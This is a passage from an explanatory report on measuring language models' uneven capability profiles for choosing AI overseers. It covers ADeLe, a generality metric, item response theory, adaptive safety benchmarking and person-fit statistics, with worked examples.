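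The question set is also limited to text. It has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so the researchers had to extrapolate the strongest models' abilities. Those models were strong for 2024 and early 2025, and today's would be even further above the range that the questions measure well. The researchers also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This made the results cleaner, but an overseer may face many cases where it is hard to tell whether the work is correct.

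The way ADeLe selects questions can also hide a weakness. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, but only 1 in natural sciences. If the model fails a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, the cause is probably its weakness in natural sciences, but the failure counts against its formal science ability. The question does not count towards the natural science curve because its formal science demand is higher. The error is largest for very uneven models, for which an accurate profile matters most.

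A level may also mean different things on different scales. Romero and colleagues tried to estimate how much rarer success becomes across the world's population with each additional level. The rule of thumb is ten times rarer, but they found a factor of about 32 for the time a question takes, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension. On these figures, two extra levels make success about 1,000 times rarer when the demand is time, but only 26 times rarer when it is knowledge. A model with an ability of 4 on every scale would therefore look smooth on an ADeLe chart but jagged compared with people.

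These factors are uncertain. Nobody has given the questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to use the results of particular groups to estimate how people in general would do. They tested this approach by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at between about 0.5 and 0.7, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made those estimates worse. It is reasonable to conclude that ADeLe's scales are not equivalent, but the exact factors deserve little confidence.

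### The generality metric

Both J and an ADeLe profile depend on how researchers divide up abilities. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, wanted a measure that did not. They compare two imaginary agents that each answer 62.5% of the questions correctly across six tasks. The first scores similarly on every task, while the second does very well on some tasks and gets nothing right on two others. They consider the second agent more general, although the first seems so from its task scores, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The second agent answers the easy questions reliably and fails mainly on the hard ones, whereas the first fails at every level of difficulty because it can't do one kind of problem at all.

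They plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1 divided by the spread of the curve that plots success against difficulty. The spread is small when success drops suddenly from nearly always to almost never. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it, while another solves half of everything up to difficulty 10. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has the highest possible generality and the second is much less general. The definition uses spread instead of steepness because real results are often too irregular to have a meaningful slope.

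Like J, generality does not measure how good an agent is, so it is useful only alongside capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposed an earlier version of the metric, illustrates this with two agents, one perfect up to difficulty 5 and the other only up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, although the first is more capable.

When a model with high capability and high generality passes a hard test, its supervisor has good evidence that it can also do easier questions, but not if its generality is low. This is an inference from the definition, since Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not study oversight, and their work covered people, animals and AI systems that predate today's language models.

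The result also depends on where the difficulty ratings come from. In the puzzle study by Wang, Insulla and Montanari, people and models disagreed about which types of puzzle were hardest. On that mixture of puzzles, a model would probably seem less general if the puzzles were rated by how hard people find them than by how hard other models do. Both ratings are valid, but they measure different things. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluation must take difficulty into account, because otherwise an average changes arbitrarily with the choice of tasks. That is a good reason to use a difficulty scale, but it doesn't show which one to use.

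### Will jaggedness fade?

People who expect jaggedness to fade may be predicting either that models' profiles will become flatter compared with people's, or that even models' weakest abilities will rise above human level, whether or not the profile becomes flatter. For example, if a model's z-scores on two tasks rise from 1 and −1 to 3 and 1, its J stays at 1, but it is now better than the average person on both tasks.

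Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last and describe it as a structural property of current systems, citing earlier research on blind spots in neural networks. They also suggest that training on tasks with checkable answers may make it worse, though they do not test this. GPT-5's scores are spread more widely than GPT-4's, which supports their view, as does GPT-6 Astra's gap between research mathematics and everyday pictures. According to Microsoft's summary of the ADeLe results, newer models are also generally better than older ones, but not on every ability.

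Morris and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that jaggedness may be a temporary stage of AI development. A sufficiently advanced system might improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses. No current evidence tests this directly. The fall in J from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro fits the idea, but it is based on only two tests, one of which the older model had nearly mastered.

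There is more evidence that models' weak points are improving. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used ADeLe scores for 21 models to track the best performance in ten groups of abilities over time. Performance rose in all ten, mostly in a straight line, with no sign of a plateau. By mid-2024, the best models had overtaken good 13- and 14-year-old students in every group where the lab could make a comparison. The lab argues that if this trend continues, even the models' weakest abilities will eventually exceed those of the best humans. Scores on ClockBench, the clock-reading test, have also risen sharply.

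The lab considers its evidence mild because the tests are text-only and include no tasks for agents. Several important model families, including Claude, are also missing. Each trend line follows the record holders for a group of abilities, so the record can't fall, and different models may hold it in different groups. All ten lines could therefore rise even if individual models stayed as uneven as before.

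The choice of tests can make models look more or less jagged. On a test with a fixed maximum, scores for strong abilities stop rising while scores for weak ones catch up, so models look smoother over time. Researchers also build new tests around tasks that strong models fail, as Wu and colleagues did with their trap questions, which makes models look more jagged. A fair comparison would give successive models the same broad set of tasks, hard enough that their scores don't reach the maximum, and compare them with the same group of people. None of this research does that. The evidence that weak abilities are improving is therefore stronger than the evidence that profiles are becoming flatter.

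For oversight, improvement in a model's weak abilities matters more than an even capability profile. An overseer can be far better at mathematics than at reading diagrams and still be reliable if it reads diagrams well enough for the work it checks.

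## How does item response theory estimate a model's ability, and when does the estimate hold?

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the abilities of models and the difficulties of items together, from one table of right and wrong answers. It doesn't require researchers to rate the items first, as ADeLe does, or try them on people. Educational testers developed the theory for exams, and AI researchers now use it to rank models, shorten benchmarks and find faulty questions. It is most useful to a supervisor choosing an overseer because it predicts how likely a model is to pass each item, which separates surprising failures from expected ones. But the predictions depend on assumptions and on having enough suitable test-takers, which AI benchmarks often lack.

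### The Rasch model

Suppose that four models answer four items. In this invented table, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest form of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability (θ) and each item a difficulty (b):

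P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance that the test-taker passes the item. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing that item. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

We know neither the abilities nor the difficulties at the start, but a program can estimate both by alternating between them. It guesses the abilities, finds the difficulties that best explain the answers, uses those difficulties to improve its ability estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a method of this kind. Researchers also have to decide where zero lies, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty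 would not change any prediction.

If we set the average difficulty to zero, the best fit to the table has difficulties of −1.3 for Item 1, 0 for Items 2 and 3, and 1.3 for Item 4. Model A has an ability of 1.3 and Model D has −1.3. Models B and C both have an ability of 0, although C failed the easiest item and passed the hardest.

The Rasch model has to treat B and C alike. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, show why by multiplying together the probabilities of a model's separate answers:

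P(all answers) = e^(θS − Σyb) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b))

S is the total score, and y is 1 for each item passed and 0 for each item failed. The denominator is the same for every pattern of answers, so the pattern affects the estimate of θ only through S. C's answers are about 13 times less likely than B's at every level of ability, so this difference can't help us estimate C's ability. Person-fit statistics use the information in the pattern that the Rasch estimate leaves out.

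An average score is therefore a complete summary of ability only if the Rasch model is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, recommends checking this before trusting a benchmark average. The Rasch model implies that the abler test-taker has the better chance on every item, so it cannot hold when one AI model beats another on mathematics but trails it on coding.

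### When equal scores mean different abilities

Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination (a) as well as a difficulty:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The larger an item's discrimination, a, the more a small increase in ability raises the chance of success. When a is close to zero, strong and weak models do almost equally well on the item. Each correct answer counts in proportion to a, so two models with the same number of correct answers can have different ability estimates.

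We can keep the difficulties from the example but give Items 1 and 2 a discrimination of 2 and Items 3 and 4 a discrimination of 0.5. Model B, which passed Items 1 and 2, then has a weighted score of 4, and Model C, which passed Items 3 and 4, has a score of 1. Their best ability estimates are 0.6 and −1.6. If we swap the discriminations, B's estimate falls to −0.6 and C's rises to 1.6, even though their answers haven't changed. The ranking of these two models therefore depends entirely on which items we believe to be informative. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences.

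Statisticians disagree about which version to prefer. Supporters of the Rasch model value its fixed unit of ability, under which a lead of one unit multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. In the two-parameter model, the same lead multiplies the odds by 7.4 when a is 2, but by only 1.6 when a is 0.5. Supporters of the two-parameter model reply that items do differ in discrimination, and that discarding items until the rest match wastes information. The Rasch model is also more practical when there are few test-takers, because it has half as many item parameters to estimate.

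Multiple-choice tests need a further adjustment, since a model that knows nothing may still guess correctly. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter (c), the chance of success at very low ability:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

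### How precise is the estimate?

An item tells us most about a model when we can't predict the result. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is at its largest, 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing. It falls towards zero as the item becomes too easy or too hard. Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total:

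SE = 1 / √(ΣI)

Suppose a model takes 40 items with a discrimination of 1.5 and has an even chance of passing each one. Each item provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information, so the total is 22.5 and the standard error is about 0.21. The model's true ability probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. Its true chance of passing another item with the same discrimination, and a difficulty equal to its estimated ability, could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

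If the model passes each of the 40 items 95% of the time, the standard error rises to 0.48, and it would take about 210 such items to reduce it to 0.21. This is a problem for oversight because a supervisor most needs to know whether an overseer will pass easy items, but those items contribute little to its ability estimate. So a small standard error may come almost entirely from hard items.

Guessing also reduces precision. If the 40 items were four-option questions set at the model's own level, the standard error would be 0.27. If they were yes-or-no questions, it would be 0.37, and lowering it to 0.21 would take 120 items. An overseer that only accepts or rejects work is in effect answering yes-or-no questions, so measuring how well it oversees will probably take many more items than measuring how well it solves problems.

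### Adaptive tests

If items are most informative at a model's own level, choosing each item based on the model's earlier responses can save time. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, did this for six safety benchmarks, where a model passes an item by responding safely. They first used a calibration cohort to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. A new model starts with an estimated ability of 0. The program gives it the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats these steps until it reaches the item limit.

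The adaptive test reduced the amount of testing by at least 80% on every benchmark where it could closely reproduce the full ranking (a rank correlation above 0.90). On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed fewer than ten of the 5,694 prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 models, also predicts performance from 1% to 3% of the original questions.

Ability estimates can also separate models that all score close to the maximum. On one of the six benchmarks, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread reflects real differences in behavior. A model with a score of 0.957 gave about 43 unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts, while one with a score of 0.999 gave one. But for the highest-scoring models, most prompts provide almost no information about ability, and one or two responses can change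 the estimate considerably.

Reproducing a ranking is also easier than finding weaknesses. Once an adaptive test has placed a model at a high level, it stops including easy questions, so it can't show whether the model fails some of them. This follows from the selection rule, though Spagliardi and colleagues did not test for such failures. One of their fixed tests would be more likely to catch them, because it draws items in turn from each quarter of the difficulty range. A supervisor could also add a set of easy items to an adaptive test and report the results on those items separately.

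### From one ability to a profile

Multidimensional IRT replaces the single θ with several abilities, which together form a capability profile. Each item has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d sets how easy the item is overall:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Suppose one model has abilities of 2 in mathematics and −1 in reading diagrams, and another has the reverse. If an item draws equally on both abilities, with a discrimination of 1 for each and d = 0, each model has a 73% chance of passing. On an item that requires only mathematics, the first model has an 88% chance and the second has a 27% chance. A test made up only of items that draw equally on both abilities would not reveal any difference between the models.

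This formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues, who developed ADeLe, give the example of recognising a person by either face or voice. In many checks, though, one ability can't replace another. If a proof depends on a diagram, an overseer that misreads the diagram can't compensate with better algebra, so a predicted chance of 73% would be too high. For such checks, a supervisor should look at the overseer's weakest ability among those required.

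Multidimensional IRT doesn't label the abilities it estimates. Its predictions stay the same if we rotate its axes, just as the distances on a map stay the same when we turn it. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, compares IRT models with 2 to 15 dimensions by how well they predict held-out answers, chooses five dimensions, and rotates them to make them easier to interpret. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, also uses multidimensional IRT to separate capabilities that contribute to the same questions.

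Researchers can instead decide in advance which ability each item measures. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They used 1,000 open models' answers to 14,042 questions to estimate two abilities for each model, one for science, technology and mathematics and one for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but a statistical model with both abilities still predicted held-out answers better than a statistical model with only one.

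A single ability described most of these models well. For 83.5% of them, the two standardised abilities differed by less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions were mostly models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose scientific ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its other ability. A developer might choose models like these as overseers.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability should dominate because language models all begin by learning to predict internet text. The high correlation on MMLU fits this, but the models used to measure it ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. The largest models do better than the smallest at everything, which would produce a high correlation even if the best models had quite different profiles. Truong and Koyejo argue that most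 benchmarks mix several capabilities. The profiles of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on everyday pictures suggest that this mix matters when comparing leading models.

### What the estimates assume

All of these item response models assume that success becomes more likely as ability rises. A wrong answer key can reverse this, because stronger AI models will more often give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Researchers can use such reversals to find bad questions. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, one group applied tests of this kind to nine benchmarks, and in the best case human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid.

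*Zipbench* (2026) tests a related prediction, that each model's success rate should fall as items get harder. It reports this pattern for 20 models on four well-known benchmarks and concludes that a single ordering of the items suits all the models. However, its plots average success over groups of items of similar difficulty, so a model could fail a few scattered easy items without visibly changing the curve.

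The second assumption is local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one item doesn't help us predict its answer to another. A model that starts afresh on each question doesn't get tired or learn from earlier questions, as a person might. But several questions may share a passage or a template, and a model that misreads the passage will get all of them wrong. If our 40 items were 20 pairs of near-copies, the true standard error would be about 0.30 instead of 0.21.

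Researchers check for dependence by subtracting the predicted result from each actual one and testing whether the remainders for two items are correlated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average correlations close to zero. On two of its benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, about 1% of pairs exceeded the usual warning level of 0.20. The independence assumption seems reasonable for ordinary question-and-answer tests. It is more doubtful when a model reviews a long piece of agent work, because a misunderstanding at the start can affect every later judgment.

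### Few models and many items

An exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks usually have more questions than models, as the examples in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Test-takers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 19 | 1,792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 48 | 12,257 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 134 | 500 |
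| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 14 | 812 |

Many items can give a precise estimate of a model's ability, but only if their difficulties and discriminations are estimated accurately, which depends on the number of test-takers. A traditional guideline is to have at least 200 test-takers when fitting the two-parameter model, and none of these four benchmarks has that many.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shows how a two-parameter fit can fail with only 15 models. The fit did not converge, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. On that scale, almost every prediction would be near 0% or 100%. The Rasch model converged on the same data and preserved the models' ranking.

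Counting models can also overstate the evidence. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. They consider this harmless for estimating item properties with so many models. Takayama and Shimizu are more cautious because the usual standard errors assume that test-takers are independent, and related models may not be. Asking one model the same question many times measures that model better but doesn't add a test-taker.

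For agents, the test-taker is a model together with the software that runs it, so the ability estimate applies to the combination. Abilities may also cluster, with many weak models, a few strong ones and hardly any in between. The estimated difficulty of the hardest items then depends on those few strong models, which is a particular problem when assessing a leading model as an overseer.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, measured how much these problems distort the results. They simulated answers under three IRT models, using item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Because they set the true values, they could measure each estimate's error. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions.

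Two of the tools are well established. Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values for all the abilities and item parameters together. The other two can handle larger tables. Variational inference approximates the full range of plausible values with a simpler distribution. The fourth is a neural network, such as the one Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed for language-model benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

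Jiang and colleagues found that the classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The scalable tools could give unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Neither kind of tool may therefore work well for a benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen models whose abilities cluster. Results could be worse on real data, because the simulated answers followed the IRT models exactly, without the odd failures that make real models jagged.

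### When difficulty shifts between languages

Even a good estimate of a question's difficulty may not carry over to another setting. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in different languages. They used two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from Global MMLU they used 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages.

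They fitted a separate IRT model for each language, then aligned the scales using the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. This accounted for some languages being harder overall for the tested models, so they could check whether any other item was harder or easier than its English version by more than the language alone would explain.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items shifted significantly. For a model whose ability matches an item's difficulty, the average shift across both benchmarks changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points, or 38 points for the items with significant shifts. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%).

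Discrimination was even less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means every language ranks the items identically, agreement among the MGSM languages was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Estimates from separate halves of the model pool agreed well within each language, so estimation noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

Unstable discrimination estimates can make a more detailed IRT model less useful. Dhar and colleagues used each version of IRT to select the more informative half of the MMLU items, then ranked new language models on those items alone. With the Rasch model, the ranking was typically identical to the one from all the items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.83 for the two-parameter model and 0.69 for the three-parameter model, no better than choosing items at random. The more detailed models fitted the original answers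 better in most cases, so a good fit was not a reliable guide to which items to keep.

All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the largest current models may handle translation better. The result is still a good reason to test an overseer in the language it will work in. Model family matters too, since Paquin and Jain found items whose difficulty varied between families even at the same overall ability.

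These shifts are examples of a general limit. According to the ADeLe paper, IRT's estimates depend on who took the test, and the method can't predict results on items that nobody has calibrated. An overseer will mostly review new work, for which no calibration cohort exists, so supervisors would have to estimate its difficulty another way, such as with demand ratings.

### Priors, checks and answer probabilities

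When there are few test-takers, researchers can use priors, assumptions about plausible values that keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Paquin and Jain, for example, assumed that most difficulties lie within a few units of zero and that discriminations are positive and usually modest. The answers from their 1,000 models easily outweighed these assumptions, but with only a dozen models, the assumptions may largely determine the results.

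A prior on one set of values may also shift the problem to the others. In the study with 15 models, the researchers kept the discriminations close to 1, and the program inflated the abilities and difficulties to compensate. Hierarchical priors are more flexible because the program estimates the typical size and spread of the values from the data, but this still requires enough data.

Standard errors should also reflect uncertainty about the items. The 0.21 in the earlier example was calculated as if every difficulty and discrimination were known exactly. Mandujano Reyes (2026) notes in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* that the neural tool and the methods compared with it report only single best estimates, and adds a way to calculate uncertainty for both abilities and difficulties without retraining the network. A supervisor choosing between two similar overseers should use these wider margins of error,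 because a small lead may fall within them.

Split-half checks test whether the item estimates depend on which models are in the cohort. Paquin and Jain divided their models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated item difficulties separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, strong evidence that cohorts of that size give stable difficulties. But each half probably contained close relatives of models in the other, so the check is weaker evidence that the difficulties would hold for an entirely new family of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a stricter division that keeps all of an owner's models on the same side.

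Researchers can also get more information from each answer by using the probability the model gave to the correct option. A model that gives it 51% and one that gives it 99% may both count as right. Takayama and Shimizu's method uses these probabilities where they are available and right-or-wrong results elsewhere, and puts all the models on one scale. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results.

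The method assumes that both kinds of result measure the same tendency to answer correctly. That assumption can fail. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic differences in ability between the two ways of testing. Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models and may not be meaningful for models that reason before answering. For those models, researchers can run each item several times and use the pass rate.

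## How do person-fit statistics show that a score hides an unusual pattern?

Person-fit statistics compare a test-taker's right and wrong answers with the pattern that the test-taker's estimated ability predicts. The Rasch model gives the same ability to AI models that pass the same number of items, but person-fit statistics can distinguish between them based on which items they pass. Educational testers developed these statistics for people, and most of the evidence about how well they work comes from exams and simulated answers. Claims about what they could reveal about an AI overseer are inferences from that evidence.

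### Copying, guessing and carelessness

*Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984) describes students whose exam scores are too high because they memorised some answers beforehand or copied from a much better student. It also describes students whose scores are too low because they write a block of answers one space out of line, find ingenious interpretations of very easy questions, or work so carefully that they never reach some easy questions.

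These students often show the same pattern of getting relatively many easy items wrong and hard items right. Lucky guesses on hard items and careless mistakes on easy ones also produce this pattern. A model might show a similar pattern if its training data included the answers to some hard questions, or if it makes mistakes on simple steps.

### Counting Guttman errors

Suppose that six Rasch items have difficulties of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Three models each pass three of them. We can write their answers from the easiest item to the hardest, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

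- 111000
- 011001
- 000111

All three models have an estimated ability of 0, because at that ability the six chances of success add up to exactly 3.

A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the model failed the easier one and passed the harder one. The pattern 111000 has none. In 011001, the model failed the easiest item and passed three harder ones, which gives three errors. It also failed the fourth and fifth items and passed the sixth, which adds two more, for a total of five. In 000111, each of the three failures pairs with each of the three passes, so there are nine.

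A model with this score can have at most nine Guttman errors. In general, a model that passes r of n items can have up to r(n − r) errors, so testers often divide the count by this maximum before comparing models with different scores.

Some Guttman errors are normal. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker has some chance of passing or failing any item, so even test-takers who fit the model perfectly average about 0.9 Guttman errors when they pass three of these six items. The count also weights every pair equally. Failing an item of difficulty 0.4 and passing one of 0.5 adds one error, although the two items are almost equally hard.

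### The standardised log-likelihood

The statistic lz, which Drasgow and colleagues introduced, takes account of how surprising each answer is. It starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model with the estimated ability would give exactly these answers:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. The expected value of l and its variance are:

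E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

Subtracting the expected value and dividing by the standard deviation gives lz:

lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

For our six items and an ability of 0, the ingredients are as follows, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Difficulty | P | Adds to l if passed | Adds to l if failed | Expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
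| −2.5 | 0.924 | −0.079 | −2.579 | −0.269 | 0.438 |
| −1.5 | 0.818 | −0.201 | −1.701 | −0.475 | 0.336 |
| −0.5 | 0.622 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.663 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.663 | 0.059 |
| 1.5 | 0.182 | −1.701 | −0.201 | −0.475 | 0.336 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | −2.579 | −0.079 | −0.269 | 0.438 |
| Total | 3.000 | | | −2.813 | 1.665 |

The standard deviation is √1.665, or 1.290. For 111000, l is −0.079 − 0.201 − 0.474 − 0.474 − 0.201 − 0.079 = −1.509. The three values of lz are then:

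- 111000: (−1.509 + 2.813) / 1.290 = 1.0
- 011001: (−6.509 + 2.813) / 1.290 = −2.9
- 000111: (−10.509 + 2.813) / 1.290 = −6.0

Negative values mean the answers are less likely than expected. *Lz*, a short guide to the statistic, treats values below −2 as a possible sign of poor fit and values above 2 as a sign that the answers are suspiciously orderly. That rule would flag both 011001 and 000111.

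In this example, each Guttman error lowers l by exactly 1, because neighbouring items are one unit of difficulty apart. If two items were only 0.1 apart, swapping a pass and a failure between them would lower l by 0.1. lz therefore avoids the main weakness of a simple count, which gives both errors the same weight.

The raw log-likelihood isn't enough because its typical value depends on ability. Drasgow and colleagues calculated it for students who had taken the verbal section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It averaged about −42 for students with an ability near −1 and about −30 for the most able, so a value of −42 was ordinary for a fairly weak student but very low for a strong one. Standardising the log-likelihood removed most of this dependence.

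### Which answers count most

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the top half of lz as a weighted sum of the differences between actual and predicted results:

l − E(l) = Σ (X − P) ln(P / (1 − P))

This makes it easy to see which answers lowered the statistic. In 011001, the failure on the easiest item contributes −0.924 × 2.5, or −2.31, and the pass on the hardest contributes the same amount. The other four answers together contribute 0.92, so the total is −3.70.

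When a model has an even chance of passing an item, the log-odds of passing are zero and the answer has no effect on lz. Adaptive tests favour such items, so they provide almost no evidence about person-fit.

Drasgow and colleagues tested lz by altering real students' answers to the 85-item SAT section. To imitate cheating, they changed 10%, 20% or 30% of a student's answers to correct ones. To imitate scores that were too low, they replaced the same shares with random choices. The statistic detected more students when more of their answers had changed. It worked best for strong students given random answers and weak students given correct ones.

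It was hard to detect when a strong student had been given the answers to a fifth of the test, because the student would have got most of those items right anyway. By the same reasoning, person-fit statistics may be poor at detecting memorised answers in a leading model but better at detecting failures on easy items.

A version of the statistic that also considered which wrong option a student chose was better at detecting random answers but worse at detecting supplied ones. Even ordinary students choose a few very unlikely wrong options on a long test, and these choices masked the evidence from correct answers that a student should not have known.

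### Infit, outfit and HT

Users of the Rasch model often prefer infit and outfit, which are based on squared differences between actual and predicted results. *A Comparison of Likelihood Ratio Χ2 and Pearsonian Χ2 Tests of Fit* credits Benjamin Wright with developing both. Outfit divides each squared difference by its expected size and takes the average over n items:

Outfit = (1/n) Σ (X − P)² / [P(1 − P)]

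Infit adds up the squared differences before dividing, which gives more weight to items near the test-taker's own level:

Infit = Σ (X − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Both should be close to 1 when the answers fit the model. Higher values mean more surprises than expected, and lower values mean fewer.

For 011001, outfit is 4.3 and infit is 2.3. A failure on an item with a 92.4% chance of success adds 0.924 / 0.076, or about 12.2, to the sum used in outfit. The two surprising answers account for 24.4 of the sum, which totals 26.0. They affect infit less because it gives little weight to an item that almost everyone at this level passes. A high outfit with a more moderate infit suggests a few isolated surprises far from the model's level, and an occasional failure on a very easy item would produce this pattern.

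HT takes a different approach and needs no item response model. It measures how closely one test-taker's answers vary together with everyone else's across the items. For test-taker v, we calculate the covariance with each other test-taker w, add these up, and divide by the highest total possible given everyone's scores:

HT = Σ cov(v, w) / Σ max cov(v, w)

Suppose the calibration cohort is five models that pass the easiest one, two, three, four and five of the six items. The covariances of 011001 with the five models' patterns, each multiplied by six to avoid fractions, are −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. They total −0.5 out of a possible 4.5, so HT is −0.11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the usual order of the items, and a value near or below zero means the model's successes bear little relation to that order or reverse it.

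| | 111000 | 011001 | 000111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guttman errors | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| lz | 1.0 | −2.9 | −6.0 |
| Infit | 0.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Outfit | 0.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| HT | 1.00 | −0.11 | −1.00 |

All five statistics put the models in the same order here, but they won't always do so on real tests. HT could be attractive for AI benchmarks because it doesn't require estimating item difficulties and discriminations from a few dozen models. But it still depends on the cohort. If half the cohort came from one family, HT would partly measure how much a new model resembled that family.

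### Which statistic is best?

In *Comparing the Aberrant Response Detection Performance of Thirty-Six Person-Fit Statistics* (2003), George Karabatsos tested the statistics on simulated answers, some of which imitated cheating, lucky guessing, carelessness, creative misreading or purely random responses. HT was best at separating these from ordinary answers, and statistics that did not rely on an item response model generally beat those that did, including lz.

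Later results make that ranking less certain. In another set of simulations, HT did much better than several Rasch-based statistics on tests of 20 and 30 items but had no advantage on tests of 10. In *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?*, Sinharay (2017) re-examined Karabatsos's simulations. On real exam data, neither HT nor a corrected form of lz was clearly better. A simple count of Guttman errors has sometimes matched or beaten more elaborate statistics.

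It seems reasonable to calculate both lz and HT and take a flag more seriously when they agree, because they make different assumptions about the items. Their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, since both use the same answers.

### Where on the scale the misfit lies

The person response function gives one test-taker's chance of success at each level of item difficulty. That chance should fall, or at least not rise, as the items get harder. The function can show whether a model failed too many easy items or passed too many hard ones, which a single number can't.

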